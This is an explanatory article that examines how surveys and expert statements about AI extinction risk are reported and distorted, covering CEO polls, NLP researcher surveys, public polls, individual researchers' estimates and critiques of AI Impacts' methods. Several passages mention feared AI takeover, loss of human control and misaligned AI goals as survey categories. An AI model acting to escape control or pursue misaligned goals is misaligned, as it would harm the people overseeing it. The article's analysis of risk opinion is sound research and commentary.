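Several well-known numbers about the dangers of AI don't come from AI Impacts' surveys. The 42% who think AI could destroy humanity within ten years are chief executives, including those of Walmart and Coca-Cola. The 36% who supposedly fear a "nuclear-level catastrophe" are researchers in language technology, and they agreed only that such a catastrophe was plausible. The most widely reported estimate of 2026, a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, is one man's opinion.

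### The chief executives

In June 2023 Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, polled chief executives at an online summit and gave CNN the results. Egan reports in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 119 of them responded. They were at the summit because they ran companies, not for their knowledge of AI. Some led IT companies such as Xerox and Zoom, and others led businesses in pharmaceuticals, media and manufacturing.

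CNN's article gives the percentages for each answer but not the exact question. The head counts below follow from the percentages.

| Could AI destroy humanity? | Share | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in five years | 8% | about 10 |
| Yes, in ten years | 34% | about 40 |
| Never, and "not worried" | 58% | about 69 |

The 42% is the sum of the first two rows. The three answers add up to 100%, so the poll apparently had no option for "I don't know" or for "yes, but not for fifty years". Executives who would have given either answer had to choose a date that seemed too early, choose "never", or skip the question. The executives also didn't give probabilities, so someone who chose "ten years" might have expected disaster by 2033 or seen only a one-in-a-million chance of it.

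When asked a second question, 42% of the executives said that the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated and 58% said that it wasn't. On the first question, 58% had said that AI could never destroy humanity. If all 119 executives answered both questions, at least 16% (about 19 people) said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the catastrophe wasn't overstated. They may have been thinking of a different catastrophe in the second question, such as mass unemployment.

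Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* changed CNN's "could" to "will," turning a possibility into a prediction. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) kept the possibility but turned the percentage into a head count. 42% of the 119 respondents is 50 people. "This decade" is also wrong for most of those 50, because about 40 of them said ten years, which would be 2033.

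None of these articles mistook the executives for AI researchers, but some reported the poll alongside experts' views. Fortune (2023) included it in an article about how AI experts disagree over the threat. CNN followed the results by noting that Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of AI companies had just signed a statement about the risk of extinction. A reader who remembers only the number could easily attribute it to AI experts.

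### The language researchers

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023) reports 327 complete responses from people who had written at least two NLP papers in the previous three years.

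About 118 respondents (36%) agreed or weakly agreed with a statement that called it "plausible" for AI or machine learning systems to make decisions that lead, this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

The 36% can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because "plausible" doesn't mean "likely". A researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% could agree with the statement, and so could one who put it at 60%. Another researcher at 2% could disagree, because she reserves "plausible" for things that have a real chance of happening.

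AI Impacts' survey, which began in June 2022, shows how much the answers depend on the form of the question. Three quarters of its respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, a chance above zero, and 48% gave it at least 10%. Both shares are higher than the 36% of language researchers who found a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war plausible, even though a nuclear war could fall well short of extinction. Language researchers may have been less worried than machine learning researchers in general, or they may have set a high bar for "plausible". AI Impacts also told its respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and it set no time limit.

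*Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online summary of the results, reports that respondents' comments also showed a wide range of interpretations of the catastrophe. Some were thinking of systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions and launch weapons by mistake. That would be a decision made by AI and could be as bad as a nuclear war, but it doesn't require a machine that is smarter than people or has goals of its own. Agreement varied between groups, reaching 46% among women and 53% among respondents from under-represented minorities.

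The figure reached a much wider audience in April 2023 through the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. On 10 April, Fortune credited it to "researchers surveyed in" Stanford's report, although Stanford was citing somebody else's survey. By then the answers were almost a year old and predated ChatGPT. Much of the coverage put "nuclear-level catastrophe" in quotation marks, but the phrase isn't in the statement respondents saw.

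Fortune also wrote that many experts consider AI a watershed for society, but that 36% "don't mean that as a positive". That is probably wrong about most of the 36%. IFLScience quotes the survey paper as finding that 23% of all respondents, nearly two thirds of the 36%, both agreed with the catastrophe statement and thought that NLP has a positive overall impact on the world. The paper suggests that these people may think the benefits are big enough to outweigh even a plausible threat to civilisation.

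Other outlets changed the verb, the adjective or the people:

- Improve the News' *Survey* had the headline "36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe". Agreeing that something is plausible is not the same as fearing it, though some of the 36% surely did.
- Fox News misquoted the statement with "possible" in place of "plausible". This sounds like a small change, but it makes researchers look strangely complacent, because a reader would conclude that most of them wouldn't even call a catastrophe possible.
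- IFLScience attributed the result to "AI researchers". That is true as far as it goes, since language researchers are AI researchers, but it is a wider group than the one surveyed.
- Futurism called the survey a glimpse into the "collective mind of the AI industry". Michael and colleagues had selected people by their publications, and plenty of people who publish on NLP work at universities.

### The public

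Pollsters have asked the public similar questions, especially since September 2026, when several AI researchers warned publicly about extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covered an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of Americans described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

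These polls are good evidence of what voters want, which matters to lawmakers, but they provide very little evidence about how dangerous AI is. For example, a truck driver quoted in the Associated Press article was mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he could answer "too fast" without ever thinking about extinction.

This coverage puts the public's answers close to expert opinion, though none of it presents them as expert opinion. Ortutay and Sanders follow the 64% with a paragraph about the leaders of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Common Dreams reported a poll in which 63% of Republican voters and 72% of Democrats supported a bill from two progressive lawmakers, then turned in the next paragraph to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. The poll results came out one day after he resigned, so the voters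 had almost certainly answered before they heard of him.

Researchers and the public can be compared fairly only if both are asked the same question. Tech Brew (2025) reported such a comparison from the University College London survey of AI researchers. Among industry researchers, 25% thought AI companies should be allowed to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI were closer to the public, and even more likely than the public to say that companies should need explicit permission from the original creator.

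### Hand-picked specialists

Some polls ask people who know a lot about AI risk, but the organisers choose whom to invite. The 59 attendees who answered a survey at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median estimate of 25% for the existential risk from AI. (An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.) That is five times the 5% median for extinction or similar disempowerment in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

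Most of this gap probably comes from who attended. The organisers described the attendees as "leaders and key thinkers in the x-risk and AI safety communities". Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to build a career on preventing it or to spend several days at a summit about it. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos arguing for some of those ideas, polled them, and then presented the result as agreement among leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject.

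The 25% still deserves some weight. These people have spent far longer on the question than the typical machine learning researcher, and some of them presumably became worried by studying the arguments. But the selection makes it impossible to separate what they learned from what they believed when they entered the field.

The summit survey has already caused one mix-up with AI Impacts' work. A reader noticed that its forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive varied much less than those in the 2023 survey, and attributed this to the newer survey's more practical definition, which replaced "all" with 90%. Another reader replied that the main reason was that the two surveys had asked different people.

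A second specialist survey, also from 2026, covered American national security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* gives the number of respondents and their profession in its title. The think tank began collecting responses on 30 April 2026 and asked 70 questions. Its *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 47% of respondents with government experience had worked at the Department of Defense, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. Many had worked in more than one. Nearly a quarter had served for at least 20 years.

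These people know a great deal about how governments handle dangerous technology, but their forecasts of the technology itself call for more caution. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who presented the findings for the institute, said that most respondents expect systems resembling AGI within a few years. She also said that a "sizable minority" fear humans will lose control of AI, and then that respondents are "very confident" that AI will be operating "outside of human control" within ten years.

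If only a minority fear losing control, the majority presumably either don't share the confidence expressed in the last remark or take "outside of human control" to mean something milder, such as software that works without supervision. A journalist could still turn the remark into an alarming headline about the security establishment.

Some of the results also come from far fewer than 111 people. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 93% of respondents favoured mandatory regulation to reduce cybersecurity risks. Only the 42 experts who completed the cybersecurity part of the survey answered that question, so the 93% represents 39 people. No news report appears to have described the institute's respondents as AI researchers.

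The label "expert" can be even looser. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, polled 350 people it calls experts about AI and international politics. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. A diplomat could judge both questions very well without being able to explain how a language model works. If a headline doesn't give the experts' field, readers have to guess it.

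### One man's 10%

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

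Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind soon put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* reported that a former DeepMind researcher told a summit in October that the chance was one in three.

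| Person | Estimate | Of what? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | no limit reported |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | one in three | AI kills humanity | within ten years |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no limit reported |
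| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | no number | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | possibly within a few years |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | no number | AI "could kill us all" | by the end of the decade |

Amodei gave his estimate to Axios in 2025. An average of the column would be meaningless, because only Hubinger and Turner gave a probability for the same event over the same period. Turner's estimate is about three times Hubinger's minimum.

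Coxon's and Hubinger's deadlines are especially easy to confuse. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means around 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" means by September 2036. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributes the result to Coxon, who hadn't offered a number. The body of the article correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger.

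The earlier deadline makes the claim much stronger. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger would probably put even less of the risk before then, because he called the current risk "low". Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI 'could kill us all'* (2026) included that qualification but put the end of the decade in its headline.

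Other outlets misdescribed the person or turned an opinion into a fact. Briefly's *Shut It Down* described Hubinger as a former Anthropic employee, but he still worked there, which is largely why his post attracted so much attention. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* attributes the estimate to a researcher, but "has" makes it sound like a fact he had discovered about AI.

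### From one researcher to "AI researchers"

Headlines also quickly attributed the statements of named people to a profession. Chivers (2026) wrote *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* for Semafor the morning after Coxon resigned. The headline refers to researchers in the plural, but the quotation is Coxon's, and the article opens with his resignation. *AI researchers 'earnestly believe' it could kill all humans* (Jones, 2026) attributed Hubinger's estimate to "a researcher at Anthropic", but its headline changed his "we" to "AI researchers". Eight days later, the summary of *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) attributed the warning to "people in the artificial intelligence industry".

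Axios similarly broadened its description of the group between two articles. The first was about "three Anthropic researchers", all named. The second, on the extinction debate, began by saying that "leading AI researchers routinely debate and calculate" the risk. Some leading researchers do, and the article names several of them, but it doesn't say how common their opinions are.

The headline writers had some excuse, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all made claims about their colleagues too. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". These are first-hand reports, and no published survey of AI company staff could replace them. But people can be bad at judging what their own profession thinks. Michael and colleagues asked language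 researchers to give their own answers and predict each other's. Respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, but only 17% did.

AI Impacts' surveys offer a rough check on how widely Hubinger's opinion was shared. Anyone who gives extinction a more than 10% chance within ten years must, to be consistent, give it more than 10% within a hundred years. In 2023, 41% of respondents to the hundred-year question gave at least 10%. So at most 41% could have agreed with Hubinger then, and the share was probably much lower, since the question also covered disempowerment and a period ten times as long. Opinions may have changed a lot since 2023, because AI has, but nobody can tell whether they did from six people who chose to speak.

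The surveys don't show a simple link between seniority and worry either. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were about as worried as everyone else, and those with 20 years in the field were less worried. These results don't refute Marks, who was writing about employees of AI companies. Senior employees there may have seen unreleased models that senior professors haven't.

Some critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he had just quit and was accusing his former employer of acting irresponsibly.

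### Do most AI researchers want to slow down?

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Digital Journal reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of those questioned in a "new survey of artificial intelligence researchers" favoured "slowing or stopping frontier AI development" (work on the most advanced models) (Sandle, 2026). The summary of the article doesn't name the survey or say who ran it, how many people answered, or how the organisers chose them. The survey remains unidentified, so its sample can't be checked.

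The claim could well be true. Marks wrote in September that many AI developers "desperately want to slow down". But without knowing who was surveyed, readers can't tell whether "more than half" describes thousands of conference authors or a few dozen people at a safety workshop, and those two groups would give very different answers.

The wording of the question would matter as much as the sample. "Slowing or stopping" combines two policies, as CNN's 42% combined two dates. A total of 55% could mean that 50% want to slow down and 5% want to stop, or that 10% want to slow down and 45% want to stop. The CBS News poll suggests that the distinction matters to the public, and it presumably matters to researchers too. Their answers could also depend on who would slow down. A researcher might welcome an international agreement but oppose her own company slowing down alone.

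Two other sources don't directly support the claim, though they might seem to. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Because it is a petition, it counts only people who agree and doesn't show what share of their colleagues refused to sign. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Those tools would make it possible to slow down if that became necessary, but the signatories didn't ask anyone to do so.

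The University College London survey did ask researchers about speed. According to Tech Brew, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% were in favour. Comparing this with the November figure doesn't show that support for a slowdown rose from 40% to over 50% in a year and a half, because a researcher who is happy with the current pace could also oppose the fastest possible development. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, which makes it a weak baseline for any trend.

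## Why do critics reject the surveys, and what is the reply?

Some critics think AI Impacts' questions and recruiting pushed researchers towards alarming answers, but the evidence for this is thin. Others think nobody can put a meaningful probability on human extinction, however a survey words the question. They are largely right about the numbers, but that doesn't show researchers aren't worried.

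### Loaded questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was one of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and focused on how much people should worry instead of on careful risk analysis. Some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher expects. He said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

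The complaint that assuming HLMI inflates people's answers can be tested, because the outcome question includes that assumption and the three extinction questions don't. If the complaint were right, the outcome question should have the highest answers. In 2023 it had the lowest, with a mean of 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question. The questions also differ in layout, which could hide some effect of the assumption. But the assumption can't be the main source of the worry, since researchers expressed at least as much worry without it.

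AI Impacts also cites the order of the questions in its defence. Half of the respondents rated problems such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, even as an example, and the extinction questions came near the end. But the other half had no such introduction, and the list of problems included a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, which weakens the defence. Respondents were split at random, so if the order matters, the two halves should differ on the outcome question. Critics can check this in the anonymised data, which AI Impacts has published.

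One part of the questionnaire does fit Dietterich's description. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI will follow its instructions to the letter, even where they differ from what people really want, and then rated the importance of the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. Some of them might have rated it lower if they had also read a counterargument. But a team that wanted only alarming results would not have asked, as AI Impacts did, how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Fifty-five percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

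The best evidence that something about AI Impacts' survey raises the answers is a 2019 survey by another team, which asked people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML to divide their probability among similar outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 took part, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The other questions in each survey or the mix of people who answered could explain the difference. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because people who prefer round numbers have few options between 2% and 5%.

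Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. He is right that this makes the answers hard to interpret, and Grace lists a similar point among the survey's weaknesses. But more detail wouldn't necessarily produce lower answers, since the loss-of-control question is the only one that names a mechanism and it got the highest answers.

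Van Erven also called such talk a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. AI Impacts did ask about those problems. Of the 1,345 people who rated the eleven scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people and 71% for worsening inequality. Researchers agreed much more about these dangers than about extinction. But Scientific American noted that the headlines that January were all variations on the 5%, so van Erven's complaint applies more to the coverage than to the questionnaire.

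### Missing people

Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, also objected that AI Impacts didn't recruit from FAccT or AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. The outcome question is about what AI will do to humanity, and people who study AI's effects on society may know more about that than people who train models.

AI Impacts found that tripling the number of venues barely changed the results, but this doesn't answer Mitchell's objection, because the added venues were technical too. Still, if authors from the ethics conferences had made up 5% of the sample, and all of them had given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance would have fallen from 38% to 36%.

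If AI Impacts should seek out people who study the harms of AI, as she argues, it should also seek out those who study extinction, and they would push the figures up. The existing sample is reasonable for learning what AI researchers think but would be poor for learning what specialists in AI risk think. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines will become smarter than people. Journalists who call the respondents "experts" blur the two groups.

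### Who paid for it?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy, a funder that promotes the movement, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist who has studied the movement's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that more people are having second thoughts about the movement's power to "set the agenda" for AI companies and regulation.

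A critic could add that the paper's acknowledgements thank Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and Max Tegmark, who had overstated the 2022 results in *Time*.

Grace told the magazine that this criticism is "probably hard to head off", though she supposed she could denounce effective altruism. She pointed out that she had written about the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that opinions at AI Impacts vary more than people think. In the group's FAQ she adds that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anybody. Much of the money also goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and she writes that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on removing a bias and end up obliged to put it back.

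This is a good answer to an accusation of rigging the results, but Weiss-Blatt was talking about who sets the agenda. A funder worried about extinction can set the agenda by paying for a survey that asks about it, without influencing the answers. Money for such surveys may be easy to find because the funders like the subject. That helps explain why the questions exist, but not why thousands of researchers with no connection to the funders answered as they did.

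AI Impacts would also have had trouble adjusting the survey to suit a funder, because it has kept almost the same wording since 2016. The 2023 answers to the outcome question were less alarming than those from 2022, which would have disappointed a funder hoping for alarm.

### Is 5% a measurement of anything?

Émile Torres, a postdoctoral researcher in ethics, commented on the 2023 survey in New Scientist and encouraged people not to panic, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence's Émile Torres weighs in* (2024). Grace and colleagues also urge caution about the forecasts. They write that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, that subject-matter experts have often forecast poorly, and that the answers vary too much for many of them to be close to the truth.

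The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go much further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

People usually estimate a risk by counting similar cases, as an insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. But AI has never caused an extinction, and the cases people use instead, such as extinct animals or the industrial revolution, don't show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

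A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and know how size relates to frequency, so they can extrapolate. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgment, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record isn't enough. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%, even for a danger that is really one in a million. Since most events aren't that rare, she will score almost as well as the other. To be 95% sure of telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and a trillion under another.

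Critics see no reason why combining many guesses should help, because the guesses may share a bias. For example, people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can easily imagine it changing the world for the worse. The critics conclude that surveying researchers and publishing the combined numbers is "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers". Policymakers also may not know how to interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

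A forecasting tournament supports some of this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and subject experts spend months forecasting and debating threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast was much more accurate than individuals' forecasts, so combining guesses helps on short-range questions. But the institute found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk. A good record therefore doesn't show whose estimate of extinction to trust, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

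The critics also advise anyone who does use such estimates to prefer the superforecasters', which were much lower than the AI experts'. The tournament results give this advice less support. On the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends putting probabilities on such events, including for policy. A reader of the original essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make their own forecast about existential risk when they say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", and that they have no more cases or theory to support it than there are for the forecasts they reject. Policymakers can't avoid guessing, but they can ask for more than a single percentage. Lohn (2026),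 in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available and recommends other ways of expressing uncertainty.

The 5% figure is evidence that researchers are worried, but it is not a measurement of the danger and shouldn't be used as one. Similarly, a patient who rates her pain at seven out of ten hasn't measured it, but her doctor has good reason to believe she is in pain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Hinton's own guess is 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun also thinks any guess is a wild one, but he considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

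Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the tournament's estimates as mostly reflecting "how much different samples of participants fret about AI". They come close to saying that the estimates measure participants' opinions, which is the purpose of an opinion survey.

### One in 30 million

The numbers could still mislead readers about how worried researchers are. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible might write 5% because it feels like a small number. An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the forecasting tournament, gives some reason to suspect this.

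In one survey, 912 college graduates gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median estimate | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | How many times lower |
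|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

If AI researchers' answers were equally fragile, a 5% median would be very weak evidence of their opinions. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a post introducing the tournament report, wondered whether everyone would have quoted experts' odds as 1 in 50,000 if the format had been different.

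Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the answer format together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. It also can't show which answers are closer to what people believe. Percentages in daily life mostly fall between 1 and 99, which may pull estimates of rare events up. Examples like a newborn becoming president may pull them down, and the median respondent judged extinction by AI a third as likely as that example. The "1 in X" format is also confusing. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers can mistake a bigger X for a bigger risk.

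Grace and colleagues concede in their paper that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though quantitative training may protect them. In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that it explains the 5% median:

- Someone who means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave much higher answers. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean.
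- As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once.
- People who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had more time to come across other rare dangers, gave similar or higher answers.

The first reason addresses rounding, but not respondents who pick 5% because it feels tiny next to other percentages. The second reason is the strongest, and the 2023 figures illustrate it. If everyone in the lower half of the general extinction group, who all answered 5% or less, really meant zero, the median would fall sharply. But the mean would only fall from 16.2% to about 14%, and 47% of the group would still have given at least 10%. The objection therefore does much more to weaken the claim that a typical researcher sees a 5% risk than the claim that nearly half see a risk of 10% or more. To dismiss the second claim, a critic would have to believe that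 people also write 10%, 20% or 50% when they mean practically never.

AI Impacts could settle much of this in its next survey. It could randomly divide the people who get the general extinction question into four groups, asking for either a percentage or "1 in X", with or without examples. With as many respondents as in 2023, each group would have about 330 people, plenty to detect an effect a thousandth as large as the one in the table. AI Impacts has already varied the answer format for the public. In its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people gave their probability of doom in a text box, with a slider or by pressing buttons.

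### Do the critics describe the survey accurately?

The Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* does not support its headline. Showing that a survey exaggerates a risk requires a better estimate of that risk, and the article contains none. Dietterich's argument also counts against the headline, because if nobody has done a careful risk analysis, nobody knows whether 5% is too high or too low.

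"Exaggerates" could instead mean that researchers are less worried than the survey suggests. The article's evidence is the opinions of three AI researchers. One refused the survey on principle, one ignored the email, and one answered and regretted it. They raise fair questions about the method, but none shows that the method changed the results. The weaker claim below the headline, that the survey "may have been biased", is more accurate.

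The article also applies an objection to the wrong result. It reports that half of respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 5% chance, then presents Dietterich's complaint about having to assume HLMI, but the question that produced that figure doesn't include that assumption.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful, but they are unfair to the survey in two ways. They write that it "has been criticized for serious methodological limitations including non-response bias" without saying whether the criticism is right or mentioning that AI Impacts had compared respondents with non-respondents. They also present the survey as an attempt to get more reliable estimates of the risk, although Grace and colleagues say in their introduction that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

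## Do only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction?

The 3% comes from a survey that asked AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worries them most. A researcher who worried most about misinformation and almost as much about extinction would count among the other 97%, so the figure doesn't measure how many worry about extinction.

### One worry each

A team at University College London ran the survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024 and reported it in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited people through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. They listed 165,226 authors of papers posted there in four AI-related categories since 2020, emailed a random 99,516 of them, and analysed 4,260 responses.

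The early coverage was about other results. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported that 54% of respondents thought AI has more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% thought the risks were greater.

The 3% comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand after trying software and finding it unhelpful. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers. The team then settled on 51 and put each answer in up to three of them.

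| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Existential risk (in 16th place) | 3.4% |

The 3.4% is about 126 people. The shares for all the categories add up to about 137%, which means many answers counted toward more than one category. Some of the 126 probably mentioned another worry too.

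"Existential risk" is also a narrow category here, with "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as the team's example. An answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went under disempowerment (1.0%), and one about AI making important decisions without being aligned with our interests went under alignment and control (4.0%). AI Impacts' extinction questions would cover the first answer and perhaps the second. Two other categories were advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). All five categories add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers are counted twice and some express milder worries.

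A combined 12% would rank first in the table, but other categories can be combined too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Most of these answers were vague. Someone who fears AI "in the wrong hands" could mean fake reviews or an engineered pandemic.

### From "most worried" to "worried"

O'Donovan and colleagues describe the result fairly accurately. They write in the abstract that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise" existential risks, and later that 3% were "most worried" about them.

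Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, had already published the figure in autumn 2025 in an article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The title's answer doesn't follow from a question about researchers' biggest worry. Karanam is more careful in the text, where she uses "most worried" and warns that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of advanced AI. She also suggests that the language of existential risk has spread from a niche ideology into the mainstream, which is hard to reconcile with her title.

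On 27 April 2026, a small blog published Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), whose headline omits the qualification. The line under the headline correctly refers to researchers' "top concern", but the blogger later writes that most researchers "aren't worried about existential risk".

The blogger also calls the respondents "the people actually building the systems", but 77% of them worked at universities or research organisations. The team's list included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it as a tool. The post doesn't mention that the answers were almost two years old.

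Another result from the same survey shows what is wrong with the headline. The team also let respondents tick as many items as they liked on a list of possible harms. According to Tech Brew, 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. When respondents had to name one thing, 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy. By the blogger's logic, only 9% of AI researchers worry about misinformation, even though more than three quarters of respondents ticked it as a harm.

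The share of researchers worried about extinction isn't necessarily nine or sixteen times higher than 3%, because extinction is so much worse than anything else on the list that people who take it seriously may be unusually likely to name it first.

### Why a top worry isn't a probability

Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, is certain to spread misinformation, and is very likely to destroy jobs. When asked for their biggest worry, 97 name either misinformation or job losses, because it is already happening or affects people they know. The other three name extinction, because it would be the worst outcome.

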